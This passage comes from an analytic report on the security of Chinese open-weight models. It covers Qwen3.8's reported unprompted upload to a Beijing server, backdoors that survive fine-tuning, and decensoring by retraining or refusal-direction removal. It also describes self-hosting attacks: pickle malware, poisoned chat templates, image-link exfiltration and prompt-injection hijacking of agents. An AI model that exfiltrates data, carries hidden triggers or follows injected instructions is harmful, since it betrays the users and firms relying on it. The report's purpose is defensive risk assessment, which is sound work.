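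Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model, The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports. The objection is fair as applied to the percentages. A half-written download command needs a web address, so the model would be expected to supply one, and the percentages don't show how often it would do so unprompted. But the first attempt happened without steering, and Cohere later published its raw records so others could check them.

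The critics also offered a plausible explanation. Alibaba probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments, and if these routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to do the same. One researcher who reviewed the records concluded that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor to take users' data. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation" and that Cohere had seen its own models find creative ways to break out of test environments.

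An accident seems more likely. A test string would tell a spy only that a machine can reach the server, and nobody has identified a dependable trigger for the behavior. But a signal sent very rarely and at random would defeat any search for triggers, and the developer could easily deny having planned it. The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) reports that Cohere thinks nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model can tell which explanation is right. Alibaba could probably settle much of this by identifying the owner of the bucket and showing the practice environments that used it. Cornelißen writes that Alibaba had not answered questions from two news outlets by 27 October, and Owen's *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters* (2026) reports that the cause was still unknown in mid-November. Either way, the behavior is a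 security problem for a company that runs the model with an open network connection.

### What the lack of a documented backdoor is worth

In July 2026 Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* noted that no solid evidence had confirmed fears of hidden backdoors in Chinese models. According to Drecksler's summary, Viola Zhou reported in early August in Rest of World, a magazine about technology outside the West, that no security backdoor had ever been publicly documented in a major Chinese model. The Qwen upload is the closest to an exception since then, but it doesn't count as one because nobody has shown that Alibaba intended it.

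How reassuring this is depends on how likely people were to find a backdoor if there was one. Let *q* be the probability, before any testing, that a model has a backdoor, and *d* the probability that somebody would by now have found it and said so. If nobody has, the probability falls to

*P*(backdoor | none found) = *q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*)

Suppose *q* is 1 in 100 and testers find no backdoor. If they had a 90% chance of finding one that was there, the probability of a backdoor falls to about 1 in 1,000. If they had only a 10% chance, it falls only to about 9 in 1,000.

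The chance of detection, *d*, should be fairly high for a crude backdoor in a popular model. Thousands of researchers have the weights, and American agencies and rivals such as Cohere would be eager to announce a real one. Cohere noticed a connection to Beijing that occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, although such a connection is easier to spot in a log than a slightly flawed line of code. For a backdoor aimed at one ministry, *d* is probably low, since most of Jane Street's contestants failed even when they knew that a backdoor was there. The difficulty of planting a backdoor can't explain why none has been found. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how a lecturer made a model write exploitable code with ten poisoned examples, for under $100.

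The record is decent evidence that Qwen and DeepSeek don't sabotage their users in general, but it does little to rule out sabotage of a particular user.

### Telling sabotage from an accident

If someone finds a trigger in a Chinese model, people will argue about whether the developer intended it. Evidence helps answer that question only to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than the other. For example, a flaw that harms people Beijing dislikes fits deliberate sabotage and clumsy political training about equally well.

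| What to examine | More likely with sabotage | More likely with an accident |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | One narrow target, with little effect from similar names | A gradual effect across many related subjects |
| The flaw | The same exploitable flaw each time, in code that works | Assorted flaws, including code that does not run |
| Other models | The flaw appears in one release, with no change in general training to explain it | Similar flaws wherever the developer used the same political training or practice environments |
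| Internal activity | A separate mechanism for the flaw, unrelated to political refusals | The same internal features drive both the refusals and the flaws |
| Training records | Examples that pair the target with flawed code, or an order to create them | Ordinary data or environments that account for the behaviour |
| Use | Somebody exploits the flaw against the intended target using knowledge that outsiders lacked | No sign that anyone knew about it before the testers did |

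R1's code mostly fits the right-hand column because its flaws are varied and it reacts to several sensitive subjects. The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a planted trigger can also respond to subjects it wasn't trained on. A Llama model trained to react to Joe Biden also reacted to Donald Trump. Training records or a real attack would be much stronger evidence, but the developer holds the records and the victim may never notice the attack.

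Researchers could test CrowdStrike's explanation that political training caused R1's insecure code without DeepSeek's help. They could retrain R1 to discuss Tibet freely, without using any coding examples, and run CrowdStrike's tasks again. If the code for Tibetan customers became as secure as the code for everyone else, CrowdStrike's explanation would be considerably more plausible. If the flaws remained, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model may learn to talk about Tibet without losing the associations with the name that affect its code.

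## R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1: does retraining a foreign model make it trustworthy?

Two American companies did the retraining half of that experiment in early 2025. In February, Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a copy of DeepSeek-R1 fine-tuned to discuss Taiwan and other subjects that China censors. Microsoft released its own version, MAI-DS-R1, in April. Both companies started from the full model and published the new weights, so researchers could give these models CrowdStrike's coding tasks, but neither model card mentions such a test. The companies mostly achieved their goal of removing overt censorship, but it is much less clear whether this makes R1 safer to trust with a ministry's code.

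### What Perplexity and Microsoft did

Perplexity's experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and the company built a classifier to spot text about them in several languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Perplexity used the classifier to find 40,000 prompts, leaving out any that contained personal information. The company then produced a factual answer to each prompt, with a chain of reasoning in R1's style, and fine-tuned R1 on these answers. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company did not disclose where the answers came from, so outsiders can't fully check the American part of the training either.

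eWeek gives an example of the change. When testers asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 avoided the financial question and repeated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 answered that China might retaliate with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

According to its model card, *R1 1776*, Perplexity used human and AI judges to test both models for censorship on over 1,000 prompts in several languages. R1 censored about 85 per cent of its answers, and R1 1776 censored none. Scores on four public benchmarks of general ability hardly changed. The largest gap was on AIME, a maths competition with 30 problems, where the score fell from 80.96 to 79.8 per cent, a drop equal to about a third of one problem. But Microsoft later reported that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at a set of maths problems in Chinese, which was not among those benchmarks.

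Microsoft used more data for MAI-DS-R1. In the company's announcement, Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues describe about 350,000 examples on blocked topics. They collected keywords, turned them into questions, translated the questions and generated answers using Microsoft's internal models and R1. They also added 110,000 safety examples from the training data Ai2 publishes for its Tulu 3 model.

On 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3 per cent and R1 1776 answered 99.1 per cent, a difference of about seven prompts. R1's own rate works out at about 45 per cent. Microsoft also used its own AI judge to score the answers from 0 to 4 for relevance to the question, and MAI-DS-R1 scored 1.3 times as high as R1 1776. These scores don't show whether the answers were true, because a false answer can still be relevant.

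The safety examples seem to have worked too. On 320 requests from HarmBench, a public test of whether models help with harmful tasks, MAI-DS-R1 complied less than half as often as R1. It refused to write a script for a romance scam, which both R1 and R1 1776 did, and it declined to print the lyrics of "Piano Man". Decensoring therefore doesn't have to weaken a model's other safeguards. However, HarmBench does not cover agent hijacking, the DeepSeek weakness that most endangered users in CAISI's tests.

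### Looking for leftover censorship

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) independently tested R1 1776 on 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored but three American models had not treated as unsafe. R1 had given a stock answer favourable to China in 97 per cent of these cases rather than refusing, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. R1 1776 gave no refusals or stock answers.

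R1 1776's answers were not always better, though. The researchers got the original R1 to reason about 600 of the prompts and answer them, then asked two OpenAI models whether its answers or R1 1776's were more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose R1's answer 58 per cent of the time and o3 62.5 per cent. In one case R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. AI judges also make mistakes, and their choices may partly reflect style. Still, Perplexity's test of evasiveness is too narrow to support the model card's promise of "unbiased, accurate, and factual information".

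A fixed list of prompts also misses any topic its compilers did not think of. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) address this in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* with a crawler that gets the topics from the model itself. They write the opening of a reply that lists forbidden topics and let the model continue it. The model then writes six requests about each new topic, and the crawler counts the topic as forbidden if the model refuses at least half of them. The crawler uses each forbidden topic to start another list.

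They first tried the crawler on a small Tulu 3 model, because its published data show which 36 topics Ai2 trained it to refuse. The crawler found 30 of them, and simply asking the model for a list found 28. On a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, asking for a list revealed none of the political topics the crawler found.

The 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 discussed all the political topics at full precision, with 16 bits per weight. But when the researchers ran a copy compressed to 8 bits per weight, it refused to discuss ten groups of topics, including Tiananmen. Perplexity's paid service showed the same censorship. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service was running the compressed model, although the company had tested the uncompressed one. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

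Rounding may explain the refusals. Suppose fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.523 to 0.524 and the compressed format allows only steps of 0.01. Both values round to 0.52, which erases that part of the retraining. Fine-tuning often makes many such small changes, so a company needs to test the exact file it will use.

The way people run a model can matter as much. Naseh and colleagues also tested DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter version of R1 and found censorship in only 0.15 per cent of their 10,030 prompts, whereas Rager and colleagues found that the same model refused to discuss a wide range of political topics. The two teams used different prompts and perhaps different settings for the start of the model's reasoning, so a finding of "no censorship" under one team's conditions might not hold under the other's.

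### Editing the weights

Newer methods need far less training. Much as with Anthropic's probe, researchers subtract a model's average activations on questions it answers from those on questions it refuses, which gives a direction associated with refusal. If *v* is that direction, scaled to length 1, they can remove it from any activation *a*:

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *v*)*v*

Abliteration builds this change permanently into the weights. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested Chinese models that other developers had abliterated and then lightly fine-tuned to repair the damage. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and instead pushes the activations along *v* while the model runs. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that this removed almost all political refusals from an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) shows that pushing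 in the opposite direction makes a model more censored.

The results are good but uneven. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) removed a "political-sensitivity" direction from four models and tested them on 32 prompts. All four stopped refusing, and three gave accurate answers. In the fourth, a Qwen model, the direction was entangled with factual knowledge. Removing unrelated directions, such as one for formality, had little effect. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) tried steering a small Qwen base model instead, but none of the 30 settings tested made it favour the right answer on any of five suppressed facts.

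Multiverse Computing, a company that compresses models, makes the boldest claim. In *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025), it announced that it had cut over 300 billion parameters from R1 and had also located and removed the weights that stored the model's political restrictions. It then trained the model further to restore its accuracy. As evidence, it offers its own testing and a few sample answers.

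### Why an unknown backdoor is harder to remove

Perplexity could list 300 topics, observe R1 censoring them, train it on better answers and measure the censorship again. Abliteration also starts from questions that the model visibly refuses. A retrainer trying to remove a backdoor has no list of topics, no examples of the bad behaviour and no score to show whether the backdoor is gone.

The training program measures the loss only on the company's own examples. If no prompt in those examples contains the trigger, a model that keeps the backdoor can have the same loss as a model without it. Retraining may still remove the backdoor, but only as a side effect.

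A company can sometimes train against a trigger without knowing what the trigger is. The imaginary assistant writes flawed code for one ministry's contractors. If a contractor fine-tunes it on thousands of files of secure code that contain the ministry's name, those examples train it against the sabotage. Fine-tuning on its own good code protects the contractor more than fine-tuning on 40,000 answers about Chinese politics would. It doesn't help against a trigger that only the saboteur would type.

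### Whether heavy retraining helps anyway

Retraining that changes the weights enough may break a backdoor by accident, because the same weights take part in many tasks. If a backdoor in the base model has a probability *s* of surviving in a usable form, retraining multiplies the original risk by *s*. But nobody knows *s* for a backdoor they have not found.

Experiments with planted backdoors have produced very different results. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning can erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or reroute it. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a backdoored model to sort news articles, a task unrelated to the attack, and the backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model sorted the articles with 91.55 per cent accuracy, against 91.68 per cent for one with a clean base, so its accuracy did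 not reveal the backdoor.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) comes closest to testing the case of a company that takes a foreign base model and does all the later training itself. The researchers trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text that included poisoned material. They then gave each a full course of clean training with example answers, preferences between answers, and rewards for tasks that a program could check, and the backdoors survived. These models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for one the size of R1, but it is a good reason not to count on clean later training to remove backdoors. The models in *Sleeper Agents* also kept their backdoors through safety training, and *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) shows that attackers can design backdoors to outlast several rounds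 of clean fine-tuning.

Pruning a model's weights as well as retraining it may work better against backdoors than retraining alone. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* summarises older research on image models, which found that pruning and fine-tuning together could weaken or remove some backdoors that either alone might not. Multiverse did both to R1, so its version might be somewhat safer from backdoors, but its announcement doesn't mention testing for them.

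The amount of retraining also varies widely. If Microsoft's 460,000 examples averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total less than a billion tokens, while developers train base models on trillions. A company building a large coding product on a foreign base, as Cursor did with Composer 2, may train on far more than Microsoft did. That should improve the odds that retraining makes the model trustworthy, but we can't tell by how much from the number of tokens alone.

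It also matters who wrote the new data, because a model's own text probably changes its habits less than text from elsewhere, and R1 produced some of the answers Microsoft used to retrain it. Those answers may also pass on traits that are not visible in the text, an effect called subliminal learning. In one experiment, researchers told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes came to prefer cats too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits can also pass between models in this way. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that reduces computation by training only a small set of added weights. Nobody has shown that Microsoft's data carried anything harmful, but reading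 R1's answers would not be enough to rule it out.

Microsoft later trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, mostly on licensed material. According to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, the company avoided AI-generated text in the initial training because it believes a model inherits traits from the models whose output it learns from. Training from scratch avoided the need for a foreign base model, but it required more than 30 trillion tokens.

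A company that can't afford this could at least estimate *s*. It could plant several backdoors in a copy of the base model, run its whole training process and see which ones still work. If none did, that would be evidence that the process removes backdoors of those kinds. But a hostile developer might have built one that is harder to remove, and the company still wouldn't know whether the original model had a backdoor at all.

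### What the maker can claim

Microsoft can truthfully claim that MAI-DS-R1 answers nearly all of the company's 3,300 test prompts on subjects that R1 often blocked, helps with fewer harmful requests, and keeps R1's general ability on the benchmarks Microsoft ran. Perplexity can make a similar claim about censorship in R1 1776 if it states the precision at which it tested the model. Either company could also publish its own training data so outsiders could check what it added. Even then, neither could justify advertising its model as free of backdoors or as having a known history, because DeepSeek's part of the training would still be hidden. Microsoft's model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, is fairly candid about this, warning that R1's earlier limitations remain, "including security considerations".

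## Running DeepSeek on one's own servers or an American cloud

Running R1 on servers other than DeepSeek's removes some of the risks, but it doesn't reveal how DeepSeek trained the model. Microsoft added R1 to Azure AI Foundry, its catalogue of models for business customers, on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released it, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft brings DeepSeek to its cloud* (2025). Amazon offered it a day later. In May, Microsoft's president told the Senate that the company's own staff could not use the DeepSeek app. That rule is compatible with offering R1 on Azure, where the model doesn't run on DeepSeek's servers.

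### One model in three places

If a firm's programmers use R1 through DeepSeek's app to help them write code, their prompts go to DeepSeek, which stores user data in China under its privacy policy, as The Shib Daily's *Microsoft bans DeepSeek app for staff over data and propaganda risks* (2025) reports. A typed question may reveal little, but software that uses DeepSeek's API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, often attaches whole files and the earlier conversation. A start-up that builds a coding assistant this way sends DeepSeek pieces of its own code with every request. Each request to DeepSeek-V3 can contain up to 100,000 words, according to Fedasiuk.

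The firm also depends on DeepSeek to protect its logs. On the day Microsoft listed R1, the security company Wiz reported finding a DeepSeek database that was open to anyone on the internet and contained users' chat histories. And DeepSeek can change the model or its filters at any time.

In an American cloud, Microsoft or Amazon runs a copy of the weights on its own machines. Microsoft promises that its platform has "no runtime connections to the model providers" and that it does not give them customers' logs or content. Amazon Web Services' *Data protection* explains that for Bedrock, its equivalent service, Amazon copies each model developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team runs and the developer cannot enter. The Chinese government would therefore have to get the prompts from an American company, although the US government could demand them under the laws described earlier.

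Customers still need to check the logging settings. Bedrock can record every prompt and answer if the customer turns this on, according to AWS's *Gen AI model inference*. These records help after an incident, but they are also another store of sensitive text to protect. AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode, required for certain models, in which Bedrock shares customers' data with the model's developer. Its European edition calls that mode "legacy" and describes another in which Amazon staff may read prompts and answers. In its launch announcement for R1, Amazon promised not to share inputs or outputs with any developer.

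DeepSeek cannot alter the copy of its model in Amazon's cloud, but Amazon can withdraw that copy or change the software and filters around it. A customer who only sends requests to a hosted model cannot examine the weights or confirm which file produced the answers. Users of Perplexity's paid service had this problem when the company ran the compressed version of R1 1776.

To run R1 on an isolated server, the firm downloads the model on one machine, checks the files and moves them to another with no internet access. Prompts and logs stay in the building, and the model changes only when the firm installs a new one. The firm has to maintain the surrounding software itself. Some of that software connects to outside servers. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running models, sends usage statistics, but not prompts, to its developers unless the user turns this off. Blocking all outgoing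 traffic also stops these connections.

The hardware needed to run R1 is expensive. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Many firms therefore run one of the small "distilled" versions, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. A firm with "DeepSeek" on a laptop may have a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, in which case it has to consider two Chinese developers.

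The table compares the cloud and the isolated server with DeepSeek's own app.

| Risk | DeepSeek's app | American cloud | Isolated server |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek receives the prompts | Present | Removed, if the host keeps its promises | Removed |
| Another company holds the logs | Present | Unchanged, except that the company is American | Removed |
| The model changes without the user's consent | Present | Reduced: the host can change the service, but DeepSeek can't | Removed |
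| The user loses access | Present | Reduced: DeepSeek can't withdraw the copy, but the host can | Removed, while the hardware lasts |
| Model files contain malware | DeepSeek's problem | Mostly the host's problem | Added: the user loads the files |
| Political slant | Present, including any filters in the app | Reduced: the app's filters go, but the slant in the weights stays | Reduced in the same way |
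| Flawed code or bad advice, deliberate or not | Present | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Someone hijacks an agent built on the model | Depends on its tools | Unchanged, apart from any filters the host adds | Reduced: the agent can't send data out, but can do damage inside |

### Files that run code when they load

Self-hosting adds a risk that app users don't face, because the firm loads files from the internet onto its own machines. Malware in those files can take over a computer before anyone types a prompt.

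The best-known danger is pickle, a format Python programmers have long used to save models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object. These instructions can call any Python function, so an attacker can use them to run system commands. The commands run with the permissions of whoever opens the file, who may see only a model loading normally.

People have uploaded such files to Hugging Face. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models there with malicious code. One of them opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the victim's machine. JFrog thought some of the uploaders might have been researchers, but the code worked. A year later another company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models on the site. The uploader had compressed them in an unusual way and broken each file just after the malicious instructions. Hugging Face's scanner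 failed to flag the broken files, but Python carries out the instructions in order, so the attack ran before Python reached the error.

Fedasiuk writes that by April 2025 Protect AI, a company that scans models, had found more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. A scanner may flag a file because it uses an unusual but harmless function, so the number of actual attacks is probably far smaller. Fedasiuk cites the figure as evidence that backdoors in weights are an established problem, but it is much better evidence of unsafe files, which such scanners are mainly built to find.

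The best defence against pickle attacks is to use the safetensors format, whose files contain no instructions for Python to run. A safetensors file has a short header listing the name, size and position of each table of weights, followed by the numbers. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their main models in this format, so a firm that downloads the originals can usually refuse all pickle files. Since early 2025, PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, has also restricted by default what a pickle file can do. This is a weaker defence because researchers found a way around the same restriction in earlier versions.

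Some models also come with their own Python code. R1's repository includes files that describe its architecture, and the Transformers library will run such files if the user sets the option "trust_remote_code". Programmers can read this source code, and most users can avoid it because the main programs for running R1 now have their own versions.

A chat template is easier to overlook. It is a small program that arranges the system prompt and the user's messages into the single sequence of tokens that the model receives. An attacker could change it so that whenever a user asks for a login page, it adds a hidden instruction to use an insecure method. The weights would still be exactly as the developer released them, so testing them with the original template would not reveal the change.

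In July 2025 the company Pillar Security disclosed an attack of this kind. Fedasiuk reports that it affected 1.5 million commonly used model files, and that Hugging Face declined to treat it as a security issue. That figure counts files in a format that can contain a poisoned template, and nobody has shown that attackers tampered with more than a few of them. A template is readable text, often less than a hundred lines long. To find sabotage, an administrator has to compare it with the developer's version, which takes minutes and is much easier than finding sabotage in the weights.

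The last of these risks is downloading the wrong model. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to give a false answer about the first man on the moon, then uploaded it under a name one letter different from the original developer's, EleutherAI. In September 2025 researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed that even a correctly spelled name can lead to the wrong model. If a developer deletes its Hugging Face account, someone else may be able to register the old name and upload a different model. The researchers did this with names that Google's and Microsoft's catalogues still listed, and got their own code to run on the cloud machines that loaded the models.

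Pinning protects against such a swap. The firm records the exact revision it approved and a hash of every file, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Its software then rejects any file that doesn't match. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, the type normally used. The firm should pin the template and Python files as well as the weights. Pinning can't show that the first download was genuine, though a developer's signature can help with that. It also would not remove a backdoor that DeepSeek had put in the original.

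### What an isolated model can still do

An isolated server running R1 would still produce the insecure code that CrowdStrike found, because the flaws come from the published weights. If a programmer copies a flawed login page from that server to a public website, attackers can exploit it without access to the isolated server.

Bad advice also spreads beyond the server through the people who follow it. An engineer might ask which encryption setting to use and apply the answer to a network the model has never been connected to. The useful precautions are the ones a firm would take with code from an unfamiliar contractor: another programmer reviews it, automated tools look for known kinds of flaw, and testers attack the finished product. These help whether a flaw came from sabotage or poor training, so the firm doesn't have to determine intent first.

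A server with no internet connection can still leak data if employees read the model's answers in an ordinary web browser. The model could include a link to an image on an outside website, with part of a confidential document written into the address. The browser would send that text to the website when it tried to load the image. To prevent this, the firm has to block outside images in the chat window or isolate the employees' computers as well.

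Giving a model tools increases the risk, because it can then act without a person carrying out what it writes. The programmer Simon Willison calls one combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read a malicious e-mail, collect a firm's passwords and send them to the attacker. Isolation removes the way to send information out, which is why Qwen3.8's attempted upload to Beijing failed.

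An isolated agent can still act on what it reads. A supplier's invoice might contain a backdoor's trigger or an instruction to change a bank account number. DeepSeek's agents were especially likely to follow such instructions in CAISI's tests. An isolated agent could delete files, weaken a program that the firm later sells, or copy secrets into a report that an employee emails to a client.

The size of the risk depends partly on how often the agent acts. If it makes *n* tool calls a week, a fraction *r* of them are harmful, and the firm's checks stop a fraction *c* of those, then the expected number of harmful actions that get through each week is

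*n* × *r* × (1 − *c*)

If an agent makes 10,000 calls a week and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, then without checks it would do something harmful about once every ten weeks. Checks that stop 90 per cent of harmful calls would reduce this to about once every two years. These rates are illustrative. People who approve hundreds of requests a day soon stop reading them, so it is usually better to give the agent fewer permissions. An agent that can read a code repository but can't change it needs far less supervision than one that can publish new software.

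Microsoft offers customers who run R1 on its cloud filters that try to block hidden instructions before the model reads them, along with alerts for suspicious activity such as stolen credentials (Microsoft, 2025). These protections may help against hijacking, where the malicious text often looks like a command. They are less likely to help against a backdoor triggered by a ministry's name, because the name looks like ordinary text.

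### What Microsoft, Amazon and Google check

When Microsoft listed R1, it announced that the model had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", including extensive security reviews. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The company gave no results in the announcement, so customers couldn't tell which attacks its teams tried or how often the attacks succeeded.

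Microsoft later said that it checks its most prominent models for malicious code, known and new software vulnerabilities, backdoors, and signs of tampering or corruption in their layers. For R1, it said, experts also examined the source code and red teams attacked the system. Since weights have no source code, the experts presumably read the programs that load and run the model.

Microsoft's examples of the "backdoors" it searches for are files that run arbitrary code or make network calls, rather than sabotage in a model's answers. Dang, an executive at HiddenLayer, the security company that supplies the scanner, describes the checks in the same terms. A Qwen or Kimi model would go through these checks before entering Azure's curated collection. They could catch the malicious pickle files described above, but the imaginary coding assistant would probably pass because its sabotage appears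 only in its answers.

Microsoft's research scanner for backdoors learned in training came a year after R1's listing. Red teams might find such a backdoor by luck or a good guess, but they had at most nine days between R1's release and its listing, and most of Jane Street's contestants failed even with weeks to search. Microsoft acknowledged this limit, telling customers that "no scans can detect all malicious action".

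Microsoft has also hosted R1-0528, a model with known weaknesses. When Microsoft listed it, Hassan and colleagues noted that researchers had found it scored lower than other models on safety and jailbreak tests. They suggested that customers use Microsoft's content filter and run their own evaluations. A model can therefore be in the catalogue without having met a minimum level of safety.

Amazon tells customers less about what it checks. In January 2025 it let them deploy R1 themselves through Bedrock, and in March it began running the model for them. AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock* advises customers to check the output for bias, monitor the results and add Amazon's "guardrails", which filter topics and sensitive information. The product page, *DeepSeek in Amazon Bedrock*, also recommends guardrails. Neither page mentions scanning R1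 for malware or searching it for backdoors before hosting it. Amazon may well have done both, since it has good reason to protect its own machines, but customers have no published results to rely on.

Google's catalogue, Model Garden, relies partly on other companies' scans. Google's documentation has described authenticity checks on models from featured partners, while Hugging Face and its contractors scan models from Hugging Face. Google blocks any that they class as unsafe, but customers can still deploy those labelled suspicious. These checks on files and origins are sensible, but like Microsoft's scans they would reveal very little about what a model learned in training.

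### Whether hosting is an endorsement

On 8 May 2025 Senator Jacky Rosen asked Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, how the company dealt with AI from rival states. Smith's answer, transcribed by Hendrix and Lennett, distinguished DeepSeek's app from its model. He said Microsoft did not let employees use the app or offer it in its app store, because of "data going back to China" and answers that resembled Chinese propaganda. But the model was open, so he said Microsoft had been able to analyse it and "change the code in the model" to remove "the harmful side effects".

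The first half of this answer is sound, because running R1 on Azure does stop the prompts from reaching DeepSeek. A company can therefore reasonably ban the app and sell access to the model. The second half claims too much. Smith was probably thinking of MAI-DS-R1, a version of R1 with most of the overt censorship removed but not necessarily anything else. Microsoft had also hosted the original R1 since January. People Matters' *Microsoft employees are banned from using DeepSeek* notes that Microsoft had not disclosed the technical details of the changes.

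Microsoft claims less in its advice to customers than Smith did in testimony. It tells them that trust in a model should come partly from intermediaries such as Microsoft, but "above all" from their own trust in the model's developer. That is a reasonable way to buy software, but customers must still decide whether to trust DeepSeek. Microsoft's reassurance adds little for firms that already do, and a malware scan gives other firms little reason to change their minds.

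Amazon also leaves its customers to decide whether to use the DeepSeek models it sells. AWS hosts instructions for blocking them throughout an organisation, which suggests it expects some customers not to want them.

The contracts also give customers little protection. Amazon sells access to Qwen on Bedrock, but AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* classes the models as "Third-Party Content" trained and developed by Alibaba Cloud and its affiliates. AWS's general customer agreement lets customers choose whether to use such content, and its standard disclaimer has long excluded any warranty that third-party content will be free of harmful components. DeepSeek offers no more protection, because it released R1 under the MIT licence, which supplies software "as is", without any warranty.

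A customer harmed by a backdoor in a hosted model would therefore probably have to bear most of the loss or try to recover it from a developer in China. Such disclaimers are common in software contracts, and Amazon uses them for products it has no reason to doubt, so they are not evidence that it distrusts Qwen. The disclaimers do show that a buyer shouldn't treat Amazon's willingness to sell a model as a guarantee. Hosting is good evidence that Amazon considers the model's files safe enough for its own machines, but weak evidence about sabotage that would harm only the customer.

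### Testing standards and liability for hosts

*Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends that the Commerce Department establish practices for these checks at cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. The tests would cover jailbreaks, hidden instructions, ideological bias and backdoors. It also recommends that hosts publish the results before they offer a model, so that customers can compare them.

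Publishing test results would be a clear improvement on a phrase like "rigorous red teaming". It would work best for jailbreaks, hijacking and censorship, where testers can give every model the same prompts and report a percentage. Nobody has an equivalent test for backdoors. A host that tried ten unlikely triggers could truthfully report that it had searched and found nothing. The guidelines could therefore require each host to plant several backdoors in a copy of the model, give the copy to testers who don't know the triggers, and publish how many the testers find. That would measure how good the search was, at least for backdoors like the planted ones.

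CNAS also proposes that the Commerce Department publish its own risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release, and that Congress give CAISI $10 million to $20 million a year for the work. Three days is enough to run a prepared set of jailbreaks and political questions, but far too short for a serious search for hidden triggers, so an early assessment that found no backdoor should offer little reassurance. CNAS replies that a preliminary evaluation is better than none, which is fair if the government publishes further results as testing continues.

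Fedasiuk would go beyond guidelines. He suggests that the Commerce Department require any model offered through an American cloud to reach a minimum score on standard safety tests, such as CAISI's jailbreak tests. He acknowledges that this would implicitly exclude many Chinese models. The requirement might reduce the help that criminals get from American clouds, although they could still download the weights elsewhere. It is poorly suited to preventing sabotage, because a model with a backdoor could pass by refusing every harmful request, and a model without one would fail if its safeguards were weak.

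His other proposals fit the file-level risks better. He wants the government to set binding security requirements for sites such as Hugging Face, including automated scans and documents showing where each model came from. He also suggests a certificate for weights, like the safety marks on electrical goods. He wants Congress to extend software liability to companies that distribute models, because nobody is now clearly responsible for a poisoned one. He doesn't specify what checks a careful host would have to make.

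The effect of liability depends heavily on whether a host must pay even when it has been careful. If it is liable only for carelessness, it can protect itself by running the tests the law expects. This should reduce malware in model files, because scanners can find much of it, but it would do less about backdoors in weights until somebody develops better tests. If the host must pay regardless of care, it has a stronger reason to avoid harm, but it may decide that the safest course is to stop hosting the model.

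Strict liability could drive Chinese models away from the companies best able to secure them. Suppose a cloud company earns $2 million a year from a Chinese model, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of sabotage that costs its customers $5 billion. The company's expected liability is $5 million a year. Tests that halved the chance would still leave an expected liability of $2.5 million, so the company would do better to drop the model. A small host with $10 million in assets has much less to fear, because it would go bankrupt long before it paid $5 billion.

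Officials in Washington have reportedly considered something similar. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* cites an Axios report that the options included an executive order imposing security requirements and liability on American companies that host Chinese models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would create enough regulatory risk to deter regulated businesses from using Chinese models. But he warned against scaring the largest cloud companies out of serving them, because this would "just drive startups to sketchier providers". Fedasiuk similarly worries that the extra compliance costs of his own proposals could push developers towards hosts in China that do no screening, which would send prompts back to China.

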